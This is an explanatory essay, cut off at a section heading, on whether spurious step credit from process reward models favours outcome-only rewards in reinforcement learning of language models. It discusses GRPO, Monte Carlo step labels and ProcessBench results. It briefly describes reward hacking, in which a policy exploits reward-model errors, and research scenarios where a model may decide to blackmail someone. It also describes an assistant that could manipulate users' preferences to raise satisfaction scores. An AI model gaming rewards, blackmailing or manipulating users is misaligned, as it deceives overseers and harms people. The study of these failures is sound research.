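# Does spurious step credit favour outcome-only rewards over process supervision?

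## Outcome rewards, step rewards and the argument between them

Large language models now solve many problems by working in steps. A model answering a maths question writes several lines of reasoning before giving its answer. A model acting as an agent may search the web, edit a file, run a program and read the result dozens of times before it finishes the job. Developers train such models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a numerical reward for how well it did. Outcome supervision bases the reward on the end result alone, while process supervision also gives feedback on the steps along the way.

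Feedback on steps can reward the wrong ones, even though it seems more informative than feedback on outcomes. Spurious step credit, as the term is used here, occurs when a model that scores steps gives a high rating to a step that appears in successful attempts but didn't help them succeed. It is the starting point of an argument that training should reward only final results that a fixed check can confirm.

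### How reinforcement learning trains a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It gives a probability to every possible next token and draws one of them. The model is called a policy when it is treated as a rule for choosing what comes next. A trajectory is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final answer. A step is any part of the trajectory that someone could score separately, such as a line of reasoning, a tool call or a turn in a longer exchange.

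Training repeats a loop. The policy writes attempts at a batch of prompts, a person or a program scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights so that text from well-scored attempts becomes more likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) boils the update down to a product of two quantities:

change in weights ∝ Ψₜ × ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π is the policy, sₜ is the prompt plus everything written so far, and aₜ is the next token. The gradient term, ∇ log π, is the direction in which to move the weights to make that token more likely. Ψₜ is a single number for how good the token was. A positive Ψₜ makes the token more likely in that context, and a negative one makes it less likely, whether or not the token actually helped. Most of the dispute over outcome and step rewards is therefore about how to choose Ψₜ.

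### One problem, rewarded two ways

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) print a solution by one of their models, chosen as a bad case. The problem is to find how many masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model first correctly multiplies three outings by two masks to get six masks a day. It then states that there are "2 days in a day", multiplies six by two and gets the correct answer, 12.

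The outcome reward is 1 because the final answer, 12, matches the stored answer. The nonsense about days doesn't reduce it. This trajectory is an unsound success, meaning one with a correct final answer and at least one invalid step.

Step scoring gives the same text a different result. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake, meaning a step that contains incorrect information or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before the mistake count as correct, and the mistaken step and all later ones count as incorrect. The first step of the mask solution therefore gets a 1 and the second a 0, even though the second step contains the multiplication the problem needed.

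Suppose the solver had written two sound steps with the line "Let us read the question again" between them. The outcome reward is still 1, but the line is harder to score as a step, because it is harmless and may not help. If it leaves the chance of success unchanged, it is an idle step.

### Checks, outcome models and process models

A verifiable reward is an outcome reward that a fixed check computes, for example by matching an answer against a stored one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes two common forms. For maths, the model must put its final answer in a set format, such as a box, so that a rule can check it. For programming, a compiler runs the code against tests. Because nobody has to read the attempts, it is practical to score very large numbers of them.

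Such checks can reject a correct answer because its format is unexpected, as Bista (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning*, and they can pass an incorrect program if the tests are incomplete. Many tasks have no such check. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists creative writing, open-ended questions and complicated agent work, where several results may be acceptable and their quality depends on context.

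The alternative to a fixed check is a reward model, which learns to predict a score. An outcome reward model (ORM) estimates whether an attempt ends in a correct result. It is trained only on the final verdict, usually copied onto every token of the attempt, so if the mask solution were in its training data, the sentence about two days in a day would be labelled "correct". A process reward model (PRM) is trained on a separate label for each step. Both kinds can output a score partway through an attempt, but they differ in the labels used to train them.

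A PRM's step scores can also be combined into one score for the whole solution. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) does this by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. Three steps at 0.98, 0.95 and 0.20 give about 0.19, so a single doubtful step gives the whole solution a low score.

### Where step labels come from

People are the oldest source of step labels. Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, paid for about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 maths problems. Labellers were told to mark a step "positive" only if it was correct and moved the solution forward, "neutral" if it was correct and reasonable but made no progress, and "negative" otherwise. But the scoring rule that worked best counted neutral steps as positive, so the score didn't separate idle steps from useful ones. Human labels are also expensive, and *A Survey of Process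 Reward Models* (2025) describes them as high-fidelity but hard to scale.

Monte Carlo labelling replaces the human reader with repeated sampling. A model continues the solution from a given step several times, and the step's label depends on how many continuations reach the known answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues used eight continuations per step in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). A "soft" label is the fraction of continuations that succeed, so six out of eight gives 0.75. A "hard" label marks the step as correct if at least one succeeds.

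This procedure measures how likely a step is to lead to a correct answer, not whether the step is true. The second step of the mask solution is false, but it already contains the number 12, so most continuations would probably report that number and the step would get a high label. Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, argue that a PRM is supposed to judge the present step, while training on Monte Carlo labels makes it predict future success, as a value model does. The labels also depend on which model writes the continuations. A strong policy can reflect on an error and correct it, and *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives this as a reason that Monte Carlo labels come out too high.

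The third source is a judge model, a language model instructed to check each step. It assesses the step itself, as a person would, and costs far less, but the kinds of error it tends to miss will be mislabelled. Developers can combine the sources. For example, Zhang and colleagues built one dataset by keeping only the solutions on which a judge model and the Monte Carlo labels agreed on where the error was.

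### Choosing with a score and training on it

A reward model can be used to select a policy's answers or to train the policy with reinforcement learning. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, leaving the policy's weights unchanged. Lightman and colleagues evaluated their PRM this way and chose not to study reinforcement learning, so their case for process supervision rests on how well a PRM selects answers.

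A PRM that is good at choosing among answers may still be a poor reward for training, because in training its scores go into Ψₜ and change the policy. In best-of-N selection, a flaw in the reward model can spoil the choice only if one of the N answers happens to trigger it, and the error doesn't carry over to the next question. In training, an answer that triggers the flaw gets a high score and becomes more likely, so it appears more often in later batches and is reinforced again. The result can be reward hacking, where the measured reward rises but performance at the intended task does not. *VeriGate* (2026) argues that policies can exploit PRMs' systematic errors and that developers should not naively use PRMs as the main reward.

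### What GRPO does with an outcome reward

Many reasoning models learn through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt the policy writes a group of G attempts, and each attempt i receives a reward rᵢ. GRPO then computes

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

that is, the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Aᵢ is called the advantage, and it takes the place of Ψₜ in the update. Two further devices, a cap on how far one update can go and a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, keep training stable.

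*DeepSeek-R1* used groups of 16. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at the mask problem are right and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update therefore strongly reinforces success on a question that the policy usually fails. If all 16 attempts succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

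An outcome reward gives every token of a trajectory the same number. If the unsound solution is among the four successes, "2 days in a day" gets +1.73, and so does the valid multiplication before it. A good first step in a failed attempt gets −0.58. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of methods for dividing credit among steps, Zhang (2026) calls this a crude approximation that still works for shorter trajectories. But trajectories have been getting longer. By Zhang's figures, a hard competition problem can take more than 30,000 tokens of reasoning, and an agent's run can take 100 turns and several hundred thousand tokens.

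GRPO can use step scores too. One version normalises the scores of all steps in the group, then gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. Different parts of an attempt then get different values, but whether these are better than a single value for the whole attempt depends on the PRM.

### The case for outcome rewards only

The argument from spurious step credit has four premises:

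1. Process reward models give credit to steps that do not contribute to success.
2. Training against their scores amplifies this error, and no available repair is good enough.
3. Verifiable outcome rewards do not give credit to such steps.
4. Outcome rewards are enough for everything else that developers want from training, including success at long tasks and reasoning that people can oversee.

Therefore, developers should train with verifiable outcome rewards only.

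The first premise is plausible given how PRMs get their labels. Bista warns that a PRM may reward steps that look plausible instead of steps that are valid, so the policy may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. We need experiments to find out how often this happens and whether it affects PRMs in general or mainly those trained on cheap labels.

The second premise contains two claims. The claim about repairs is much stronger, since a single working repair would refute it. DeepSeek's developers acted on something close to this premise when they kept learned reward models out of their reasoning training, citing reward hacking and the resources needed for retraining. But they excluded ORMs as well as PRMs. They objected to learned scores, so their objection doesn't apply to step scores that aren't learned. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon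 Agentic Reasoning* (2026) cites methods that reward intermediate steps in this way, through symbolic checks and deterministic rules.

The third premise seems to conflict with the GRPO formula, which assigns the same positive advantage to every token of an attempt that reaches the right answer through unsound reasoning. Defenders of the premise can reply that a phrase with no effect on the answer should appear in failures about as often as in successes, so the increases and decreases in its probability cancel out over many attempts. This requires enough samples, and it doesn't apply to a false step that actually leads to the right answer.

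The conclusion needs the fourth premise to justify the word "only". Without it, the other three would show that step scores have a drawback that outcome rewards avoid, but a developer might still accept that drawback to get something outcome rewards can't supply. Uesato and colleagues set a narrower condition, which is that outcome feedback tends to suit tasks with a "reliable and complete evaluation metric" and process feedback suits the rest. A unit test may be reliable without being complete. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports that outcome rewards give no guidance about the reasoning and leave room for shortcuts, while step feedback can make the reasoning needlessly long.

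Advocates of process supervision point to several weaknesses in rewarding only the final result. *The spectrum* (2022), by the AI research organisation Ought, imagines a system that advises on business decisions. Outcome training would favour decisions whose returns look good in hindsight, while process training would favour those that look good in advance to a human supervisor with tools for examining them. For long-range forecasts and policy decisions, outcomes may arrive too late to train on. Lightman and colleagues add that most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so a bare "wrong" carries little information, while a step label shows where the error is. They also consider it safer to reward reasoning that people endorse than to treat results as a proxy for it. Zhang observes that in a long agent run, an outcome reward penalises one wrong tool call at turn 3 no more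 than the dozens of correct actions after it. Uesato and colleagues describe an assistant rewarded for the total satisfaction its users report, which could raise that total by steering users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead evaluate each action on its own, an action earns nothing extra for causing a later shift in users' preferences, so training gives the assistant no incentive to cause one.

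## What it means for a step to earn credit it did not cause

A step can be good in at least four senses. It may be logically correct. It may leave the attempt in a strong position, which gives it a high value. It may be better than what the policy would usually have written there, which gives it a positive advantage. Or it may have made a causal difference, meaning the attempt would have gone worse without it. A step can be good in some of these senses but not others, so a score that measures one can mislead anyone who treats it as a measure of another.

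### Five steps of algebra

Suppose a small model has to find the largest real solution of x⁴ − 5x² + 4 = 0, and 60% of its attempts succeed. In one attempt, it restates the problem, then substitutes u for x² to get u² − 5u + 4 = 0. It makes a sign error and factorises this as (u + 1)(u + 4), which would leave no real solution. It notices the error and corrects the factors to (u − 1)(u − 4). Then it writes "let me double-check" but doesn't check anything, and gives the right answer, 2.

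The values below are invented, but an experimenter could measure real ones by stopping the attempt after each step and having the model finish it many times.

| Step | Logically correct? | Value after the step | Advantage | Uniform outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | Yes | 0.60 | 0 | +0.82 |
| Substitutes u for x² | Yes | 0.90 | +0.30 | +0.82 |
| Makes the sign error | No | 0.40 | −0.50 | +0.82 |
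| Corrects the sign | Yes | 0.90 | +0.50 | +0.82 |
| "Let me double-check" | Yes | 0.90 | 0 | +0.82 |

Correctness depends only on the mathematics, and *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* treats it as an intrinsic property of the step that shouldn't change with the model that continues the solution. But the restatement and the empty remark are marked correct, just like the substitution, because neither contains anything false. The marks also depend on the marking convention. Under the rule that Uesato and colleagues used, everything after the first major mistake counts as incorrect, so the correction would be marked incorrect too.

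Value is the expected final reward given everything written so far:

V(s) = E[R | s]

With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, this is the probability of success. It describes the position after a step, so it combines the effect of that step with the effects of earlier ones. The probability is 0.90 after the empty remark only because a good substitution and a good repair came before it.

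Advantage removes that inheritance. Write Q(s, a) = E[R | s, a] for the expected reward once the policy has taken step a in state s. Then

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

In a purely written solution, a step only adds text, so its advantage is the value after the step minus the value before it. The five advantages add up to 0 + 0.30 − 0.50 + 0.50 + 0 = 0.30. This equals the rise from 0.60 to 0.90, because each value in between is added once and subtracted once. The error and its repair cancel, so together they earn no net credit. Writing down the right answer adds the last 0.10.

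An agent's advantages need more careful interpretation, because the environment responds between steps. If a web search happens to return the one page the agent needs, the chance of success may rise by more than the decision to search should get credit for. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) splits the total reward of an attempt into a part that the agent's actions caused and a part outside its control.

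The last column shows the credit GRPO assigns. In a group where 60% of attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.60 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so every token of a successful attempt gets +0.82. This number is also called an "advantage" in GRPO, but it compares whole attempts and does not measure the effect of single steps.

A hard Monte Carlo label uses the same continuations as the value estimate but discards most of the information, because it marks a step correct if even one of the eight continuations succeeds. After the sign error, each continuation succeeds with probability 0.40, so all eight fail with probability 0.6⁸, or about 0.017, and the error is marked correct about 98% of the time. This rule is more likely than not to reject a step only if the chance of success after it is below roughly 8%.

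On a hard problem, the rule makes the opposite error. If the chance of success is 5% both before and after a correct step, all eight continuations fail about two times in three, and the rule labels the step "incorrect". A soft label for the sign error would be 0.40 on average, which at least reflects the drop, but the harmless restatement would also get only 0.60.

### Choosing what to compare a step with

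Saying that a step made a difference means comparing it with something that didn't happen. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the task as working out what would have followed from different actions "with everything else remaining the same". Choosing the different action is difficult because a language model could have written any number of other sentences, whereas a drug trial often has one obvious alternative, such as a placebo.

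In *Direct Advantage Estimation*, Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021) define an action's causal effect by comparing its result with what would normally have happened, meaning the average over the policy's own choices. This effect is exactly the advantage. They assume that the agent can observe everything relevant about its situation, and they expect harder cases to need additional methods.

The definition in Zhang's 2026 survey leaves the comparison open and requires researchers to state it:

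Δ(q; ρ) = E[R(with a) − R(with a′) | same state before the step, a′ drawn from q, protocol ρ]

Here a is the step the model took and a′ is a reference step, drawn from a distribution q that the researcher declares. The protocol ρ specifies which policy continues after the step, for how long, how the result is checked and how randomness is handled. Both branches must start from the same restored state. If q is the policy's own distribution and the policy also generates the continuation, Δ is the advantage. Other choices give other quantities, and Zhang warns against reducing them all to one number called "credit".

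The substitution's value depends on q. Suppose the model finds the substitution half the time, which gives it a 0.90 chance of success, and otherwise tries a weaker opening with a 0.30 chance. The average is 0.60, so the substitution is worth +0.30 compared with the model's usual behaviour. It is worth +0.60 compared with one of the weaker openings, and nothing compared with a different method that also leads to 0.90.

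Now suppose training continues until the model always makes the substitution. The value before the step is then already 0.90, so the advantage of making it falls to zero, even though the solution still depends on it. A line with zero advantage can therefore be one that contributes nothing or an essential one that the model always includes. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs another comparison, such as leaving the line out. In the example, the restatement and "let me double-check" contribute nothing by that test either.

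Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) show the same dependence in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, using a small grid game where an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. They compared one perfect 13-step run with two reference policies. When the reference agent moved at random, credit spread almost evenly over the steps, since any of them could have gone wrong. When the reference agent already knew how to walk towards the goal but couldn't use keys or doors, the steps after the door got almost no credit, because it would have taken them anyway. The credit went instead to picking up the key, opening the door and the steps in the first room that the reference agent would have got wrong.

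### Measuring the difference in real reasoning

Researchers have begun to make such comparisons on the reasoning of language models. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) had a 14-billion-parameter model solve maths problems. For each sentence of its reasoning, they ran 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 in which the model wrote a new one in its place. They counted only replacements that differed in meaning from the original.

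One of their solutions resembles the algebra example. The question was how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first headed towards 20, counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, and the success rate of its continuations declined over several sentences. Sentence 13 began a conversion through decimal and sharply raised the rate, and the model went on to reach the correct answer, 19. When the researchers instead made the model answer immediately after each sentence, sentence 13 no longer appeared important, because the calculation it started had not yet been done. Across their set of solutions, forced answers made calculations look most important, whereas resampling made plans and moments of doubt or backtracking look most important.

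*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) instead compares each step with a copy whose numbers are slightly altered. It measures how much the swap changes the model's confidence in its original answer, once with the earlier steps intact and once with those altered too. The intact version tests whether the step is necessary, and the altered version tests whether it can lead to the answer by itself. When the two effects were averaged, more than 30% of the steps that Kimi-K2.6, a large open-weight model, wrote on competition maths problems had almost no influence. These steps can include self-checks, as in the algebra example. The measure ignores direction, so a damaging sign error counts as influential. It also shows whether a model uses the numbers in a step, which isn't quite the same as whether it would do worse without the step.

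The source of the replacement matters too. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied test scenarios in which a model may decide to blackmail someone, and inserted sentences meant to discourage it. Handwritten sentences hardly changed the outcome. Sentences with similar meaning that the model itself had produced at that point changed it much more, in some cases ending the blackmail entirely. The paper also found that models often bring back an idea after someone removes it, so a test that deletes the substitution might find little effect because the model substitutes one line later.

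Changing one step at a time can miss contributions that overlap. *MemCredit* (2026) notes that when two of a web agent's stored memories contain the same necessary fact, removing either one alone may have no effect. One remedy is the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages what each member adds to a group over every order in which the group could form. If the model had written its substitution twice, and either copy alone was enough to raise the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.90, each copy would get a credit of 0.15.

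A careless rerun can also make an irrelevant step appear to matter. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) redraws one step of an agent's run, lets the agent continue, and compares the results with the original run. If the redrawn step comes early, everything after it is new as well, including the pivotal decision, so the early step appears to have an effect. In the algebra example, the original run succeeded, so its success counts as 1, while redrawing from the restatement onwards would lower the success rate to 0.60. The restatement would then appear to contribute 0.40, although it did nothing. Zhang's contrast avoids this by using the same protocol for the later steps in both branches.

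### Idle steps, repaired errors and style

Li and colleagues' first requirement for assigning credit is that an action that didn't cause the outcome should get none. Spurious step credit breaks this rule. A step receives it when it is rewarded because it correlates with success, even though it made no positive difference relative to a stated reference.

Their simplest test is a game in which the first move chooses between two branches. On the "skill" branch, the last move decides whether the player wins. On the "luck" branch, a coin toss decides, so the last move precedes a win half the time but never causes one. Among the methods they compared, only the advantage and their own measure gave that move zero credit. But the advantage also fails to credit choosing the skill branch when the policy moves at random, because both branches then lead to a win half the time.

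False reasoning and spurious credit are different faults. The line about "2 days in a day" in the mask solution is nonsense, but it probably raised the chance of success because it also does the multiplication the problem needs. Rewarding that line rewards invalid reasoning, and a causal measure wouldn't necessarily catch the mistake, so anyone who wants both valid reasoning and causal contribution has to test for each.

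Idle steps earn credit they did not cause when they are rewarded for the position after the step rather than for any change they made. The restatement scores 0.60 by value and the empty remark scores 0.90, and both count as correct, although neither changed anything. The values are accurate, and subtracting the value before each step reduces its credit to zero.

A repaired error gets credit for what the model did afterwards. The sign error halved the attempt's chance of success, but hard Monte Carlo labelling almost always marks it as correct because enough continuations recover. The uniform outcome reward gives it +0.82 in this attempt. Accurate advantages would again solve the problem by assigning −0.50 to the error and +0.50 to the repair.

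Style is harder to deal with, because the value estimate can be wrong. Suppose the model tends to write "let me double-check" when a solution is going well, so that the phrase occurs in 80% of successful attempts and 40% of failed ones. With an overall success rate of 60%, attempts containing the phrase succeed 75% of the time. A reward model that can't check the algebra may learn to raise its estimate from 0.60 to 0.75 when the phrase appears. Subtracting the earlier score would leave a jump of 0.15 that looks like a real advantage, even though adding the phrase to a solution wouldn't improve it.

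*Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes this as confounding, in which a hidden factor influences two things at once. In their account, a feature such as a stock phrase or the length of a step affects how the reasoning is written, and the people or programs that label the steps also tend to favour it. A PRM trained on those labels learns the preference along with the logic. In the extreme case, where labellers approve nearly every step with the feature and almost none without it, the PRM becomes a detector of the feature. In one solution shown in the paper, the PRM gave a score of 0.973 to a step containing the condition 5 ≤ x ≤ −5, which no number can satisfy.

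Their correction averages the score over both possibilities for the feature, whichever one the text actually has:

E[Y | do(X)] = Σ_z E[Y | X, Z = z] P(Z = z)

X is the reasoning, Y is the score, and Z indicates whether the feature is present. The notation do(X) means setting the reasoning deliberately instead of observing it. The formula removes only the influence of features that someone has identified and measured.

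### When the causal difference can be found

Zhang proves two results about when the contrast Δ can be determined from data. The positive result applies when an experimenter can save the state before a step, run the actual step, then restore the state and run a reference step. If both steps are possible and have a clear meaning, and both branches then follow the same declared protocol, the average difference in reward over many such pairs is an unbiased estimate of Δ. Using the same random numbers in both branches may make the estimate less noisy, but it doesn't change the quantity being estimated.

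An unbiased estimate of a step's effect can still be imprecise. If the success rate is 0.90 with or without the line "let me double-check", eight continuations per branch give an estimated difference with a standard error of 0.15, which is far too large to distinguish a line with no effect from one that raises the success rate by five or ten percentage points. Narrowing the 95% confidence interval to plus or minus 0.05 would take about 280 continuations per branch.

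Restoring the state also takes work. For a written solution, an experimenter can feed the saved text back into the model, but Zhang notes that this isn't identical to resuming the interrupted computation, and recommends repeating supposedly identical branches to see how much they differ. For an agent, the state includes things outside the model, such as the contents of a database or a half-completed web form, which a saved conversation doesn't restore.

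The negative result is that text logs alone may not reveal even whether a step helped or harmed. Imagine an agent that submits web forms. An icon on the screen shows whether the page is out of date, which happens half the time. The agent sees the icon, but the log stores only text. The agent reloads the page when it is out of date, leaves it alone otherwise, and every submission succeeds. Two different worlds would produce this same log:

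- In one, an outdated page rejects the form, and reloading a current page does no harm. Choosing to reload raises the success rate by one half on average, since it rescues the outdated pages and makes no difference to the others.
- In the other, an outdated page would have accepted the form anyway, and reloading a current page wipes it. Choosing to reload lowers the success rate by one half on average.

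The text before the decision is always the same, half the runs contain a reload, and all of them succeed. Neither more runs of the same kind nor a better reward model trained on them would help, because the log never contains the cases that distinguish the two worlds. An experimenter who could restore the page and try the other action would quickly find out which world they were in.

Logs can support a causal conclusion without reruns if two conditions hold. Among cases that look alike in the log, the choice of step must be unrelated to how each option would have turned out, and both options must have some chance of occurring. These conditions are easier to meet for a written maths solution than for the web agent. If the log holds the model's full input, the random draw of the next token works much like the random assignment of patients in a trial. But a long stretch of reasoning hardly ever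 recurs word for word, so there is seldom a second case to compare.

Zhang doesn't show that any particular training method meets these conditions. He classes the scores of PRMs and judge models as predictions or proxies unless someone has calibrated them against suitable continuations or interventions. Uncalibrated scores may still be useful for training.

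## Why process reward models score idle and false steps highly

A PRM's scores are predictions, so researchers can test them on steps that people have already judged. In early results, a PRM trained on human labels picked out correct solutions clearly more often than an ORM did. Most later PRMs were trained on cheaper labels, and many of them did badly in tests of whether they could find a wrong step.

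### A strong start with human labels

Lightman and colleagues built a process reward model (PRM) and an outcome reward model (ORM) from GPT-4 and tested them on MATH, a collection of competition problems. A fixed third model generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. In best-of-N selection, each reward model selected one solution per problem, and a program checked its final answer. The PRM's selection was correct on 78.2% of the problems. The ORM did only slightly better than majority voting, which takes the most common answer. The PRM's lead grew as the number of solutions to choose from increased.

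The PRM's advantage also held on new material. It chose correctly on 72.9% of 234 questions from recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and contest maths, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting.

However, the two reward models had learned from very different data. The human labellers mostly saw solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each. The ORM learned from about ten times as many solutions, drawn at random. For a fairer comparison, the researchers used the large PRM in place of the labellers and trained small reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of label: the large PRM's verdict on each step, its verdict on the whole solution, and a check of the final answer. The step verdicts gave the best results at every dataset size. The PRM's whole-solution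 verdicts also did noticeably better than answer checks. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, which an answer check always labels correct.

They cautioned that correct answers reached through unsound reasoning may be a bigger problem in MATH than in other domains, so the dataset may make answer checking look worse than it is. They therefore considered the whole-solution verdicts the more relevant baseline for outcome supervision.

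The program checked only final answers, so a PRM that picked an unsound success got full marks. The 78.2% figure therefore shows that the PRM was good at finding right answers, but it is only indirect evidence that the PRM could tell right steps from wrong ones.

### Cheaper labels and a test of single steps

In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team reported training PRMs on Monte Carlo labels instead of human ones. They collected about 500,000 problems with known answers, generated six to eight solutions to each, and labelled each step by running eight continuations from it. None of the resulting PRMs beat majority voting on average in best-of-8 selection.

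To find out why, "The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning" compared three sources of step labels. It labelled 860,000 solutions twice, once with Monte Carlo continuations and once with a judge model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, that checked each step. The human labels came from Lightman and colleagues' PRM800K dataset, which had about 264,000 samples left after overlaps with the test problems were removed.

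They then gave the PRMs two tests. One was best-of-8 selection on seven sets of problems. The other was ProcessBench, a benchmark of model-written solutions in which annotators have marked the first wrong step or recorded that there is none. Its problems range from school arithmetic (GSM8K) through MATH to two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. A PRM gets one accuracy for flawed solutions, where it must name exactly the right step, and another for sound solutions, which it must pass as sound. The reported F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

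F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

where a and b are the two accuracies. A PRM that approves every step has an accuracy of 100% on sound solutions and 0% on flawed ones, so its F1 is 0.

| Source of labels | Samples | ProcessBench, average F1 | Best-of-8, average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, eight continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human labellers | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

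PRMs trained on human labels were the best at finding wrong steps, with less than a third of the data. The human labels covered only MATH problems, yet they helped most on the olympiad sets. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on human labels scored 44.3 and the one trained on Monte Carlo labels scored 19.8. Monte Carlo labels gave the best result only on GSM8K.

On Omni-MATH, the Monte Carlo PRM located the first error in only 12% of flawed solutions and found fault with 46% of the sound ones. Both mistakes are consistent with how hard labels work, since they tend to pass repaired errors, such as the sign error in the algebra example, and to fail correct steps on very hard problems. Monte Carlo labels can therefore make a PRM reject correct steps as well as accept wrong ones. Another PRM, which the team trained on an older public set of Monte Carlo labels called Math-Shepherd, erred almost entirely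 by accepting wrong steps. It passed 95% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions and located 4% of the errors.

Zhang and colleagues raised the share of continuations that had to succeed before a step counted as correct, and results on both tests got worse as this threshold rose. This is probably because a higher threshold catches more repaired errors but also marks more correct steps on hard problems as wrong.

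### Why the ranking reversed

The three label sources rank in the opposite order on the best-of-8 test from their order on ProcessBench. Their best-of-8 scores differ by only one percentage point from top to bottom, and majority voting beat all three PRMs with 66.2%. The reversal alone would be weak evidence, but Zhang and colleagues gave an explanation they could test separately.

Best-of-8 selection counts a solution as correct if its final answer is right, even if its reasoning is wrong. Suppose one candidate for the mask problem contains the line about "2 days in a day" but ends with the right answer, 12, while another reasons soundly until a slip in its last line. A PRM that penalises the false line may pick the second candidate and be marked wrong, whereas a PRM that predicts whether the final answer is right picks the first and is marked correct. Monte Carlo labels train a PRM to make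 that prediction, so they suit this test well. The Qwen team read correct-answer solutions by a 7-billion-parameter maths model and found reasoning errors in a substantial share of them, more often on harder problems.

The Qwen team then took the 521 ProcessBench solutions with a right answer and a wrong step, and checked how often PRMs located the error. The PRMs trained on the three kinds of label ranked in the opposite order from best-of-8. Among PRMs released by other groups, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B located 13.9% of the errors, averaged over the four problem sets, and the best, Skywork-PRM-7B, located 27.8%. The Qwen team's own PRM trained on human labels located only 38.2%. These averages are somewhat inflated, because GSM8K supplied just seven of the solutions but counts for a quarter of the average. If every solution counts equally, Skywork-PRM-7B located about 17% and the human-label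 PRM about 33%.

Some of these PRMs had also shifted towards judging the final answer. When a developer multiplies the step scores or takes the lowest one, the lowest score largely determines the solution's overall score. Four of the released PRMs gave their lowest score to the last step, which normally states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. Zhang and colleagues blame tuning PRMs for best-of-N selection, which they think makes them behave like ORMs. When the team ran an actual ORM on each partial solution, the ORM scored 38.9 on ProcessBench, higher than six of the seven PRMs from other groups, although it was also a much larger model.

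A failed experiment by Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, suggests how such a drift can happen. They wanted to train a PRM from final answers alone, on the principle that a solution is only as good as its worst step. They first used the highest error probability anywhere in a solution as the prediction for the whole solution. The PRM soon produced meaningful scores only at the end and a constant value everywhere else. At the last step, the model has the entire solution as input, so it can predict the outcome without learning to judge earlier steps.

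Jia and colleagues avoided the collapse with a weighted average that gives every step some influence but weights the most suspicious steps more heavily. Their PRM reached 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 for Monte Carlo labels on the same solutions. They acknowledge that their PRM still lags behind those trained on human step labels.

### What filtering the labels achieved

To remedy this, the Qwen team filtered out solutions on which the judge model and the Monte Carlo labels disagreed, which left about 40% of the 860,000. A PRM trained on the remaining solutions did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set.

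Zhang and colleagues trained the PRMs they released on 1.5 million solutions, filtered from 3 million. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and the 72-billion-parameter model scored 78.3, while the best PRM from another group scored 42.1. Both also beat majority voting in best-of-8 selection, scoring 67.6% and 69.3%. But in solutions that reached the right answer through faulty steps, they located only 53.9% and 58.1% of the errors.

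The rise from 40.1 to 73.5 with a PRM of the same size suggests that the labels caused much of the problem, though the released model also had more data. The first premise of the argument for outcome rewards, that PRMs credit steps which don't contribute, therefore applies to PRMs of very different quality. Among solutions that reach the right answer through unsound reasoning, a PRM that locates 14% of the errors and one that locates 58% are both imperfect, but the second gives a much more useful score.

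Best-of-8 results barely differ between PRMs that judge steps well and those that judge them badly. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) used ten PRMs to choose among solutions from a strong maths model, and the average accuracies all lay between 60.0% and 60.8%. The ten included the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM and another that had scored only 26.6 on ProcessBench. Gadetsky and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy is an incomplete guide to its usefulness. Their result equally suggests that best-of-8 selection is a poor test of whether a PRM can judge steps.

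### Too many correct steps in the training data

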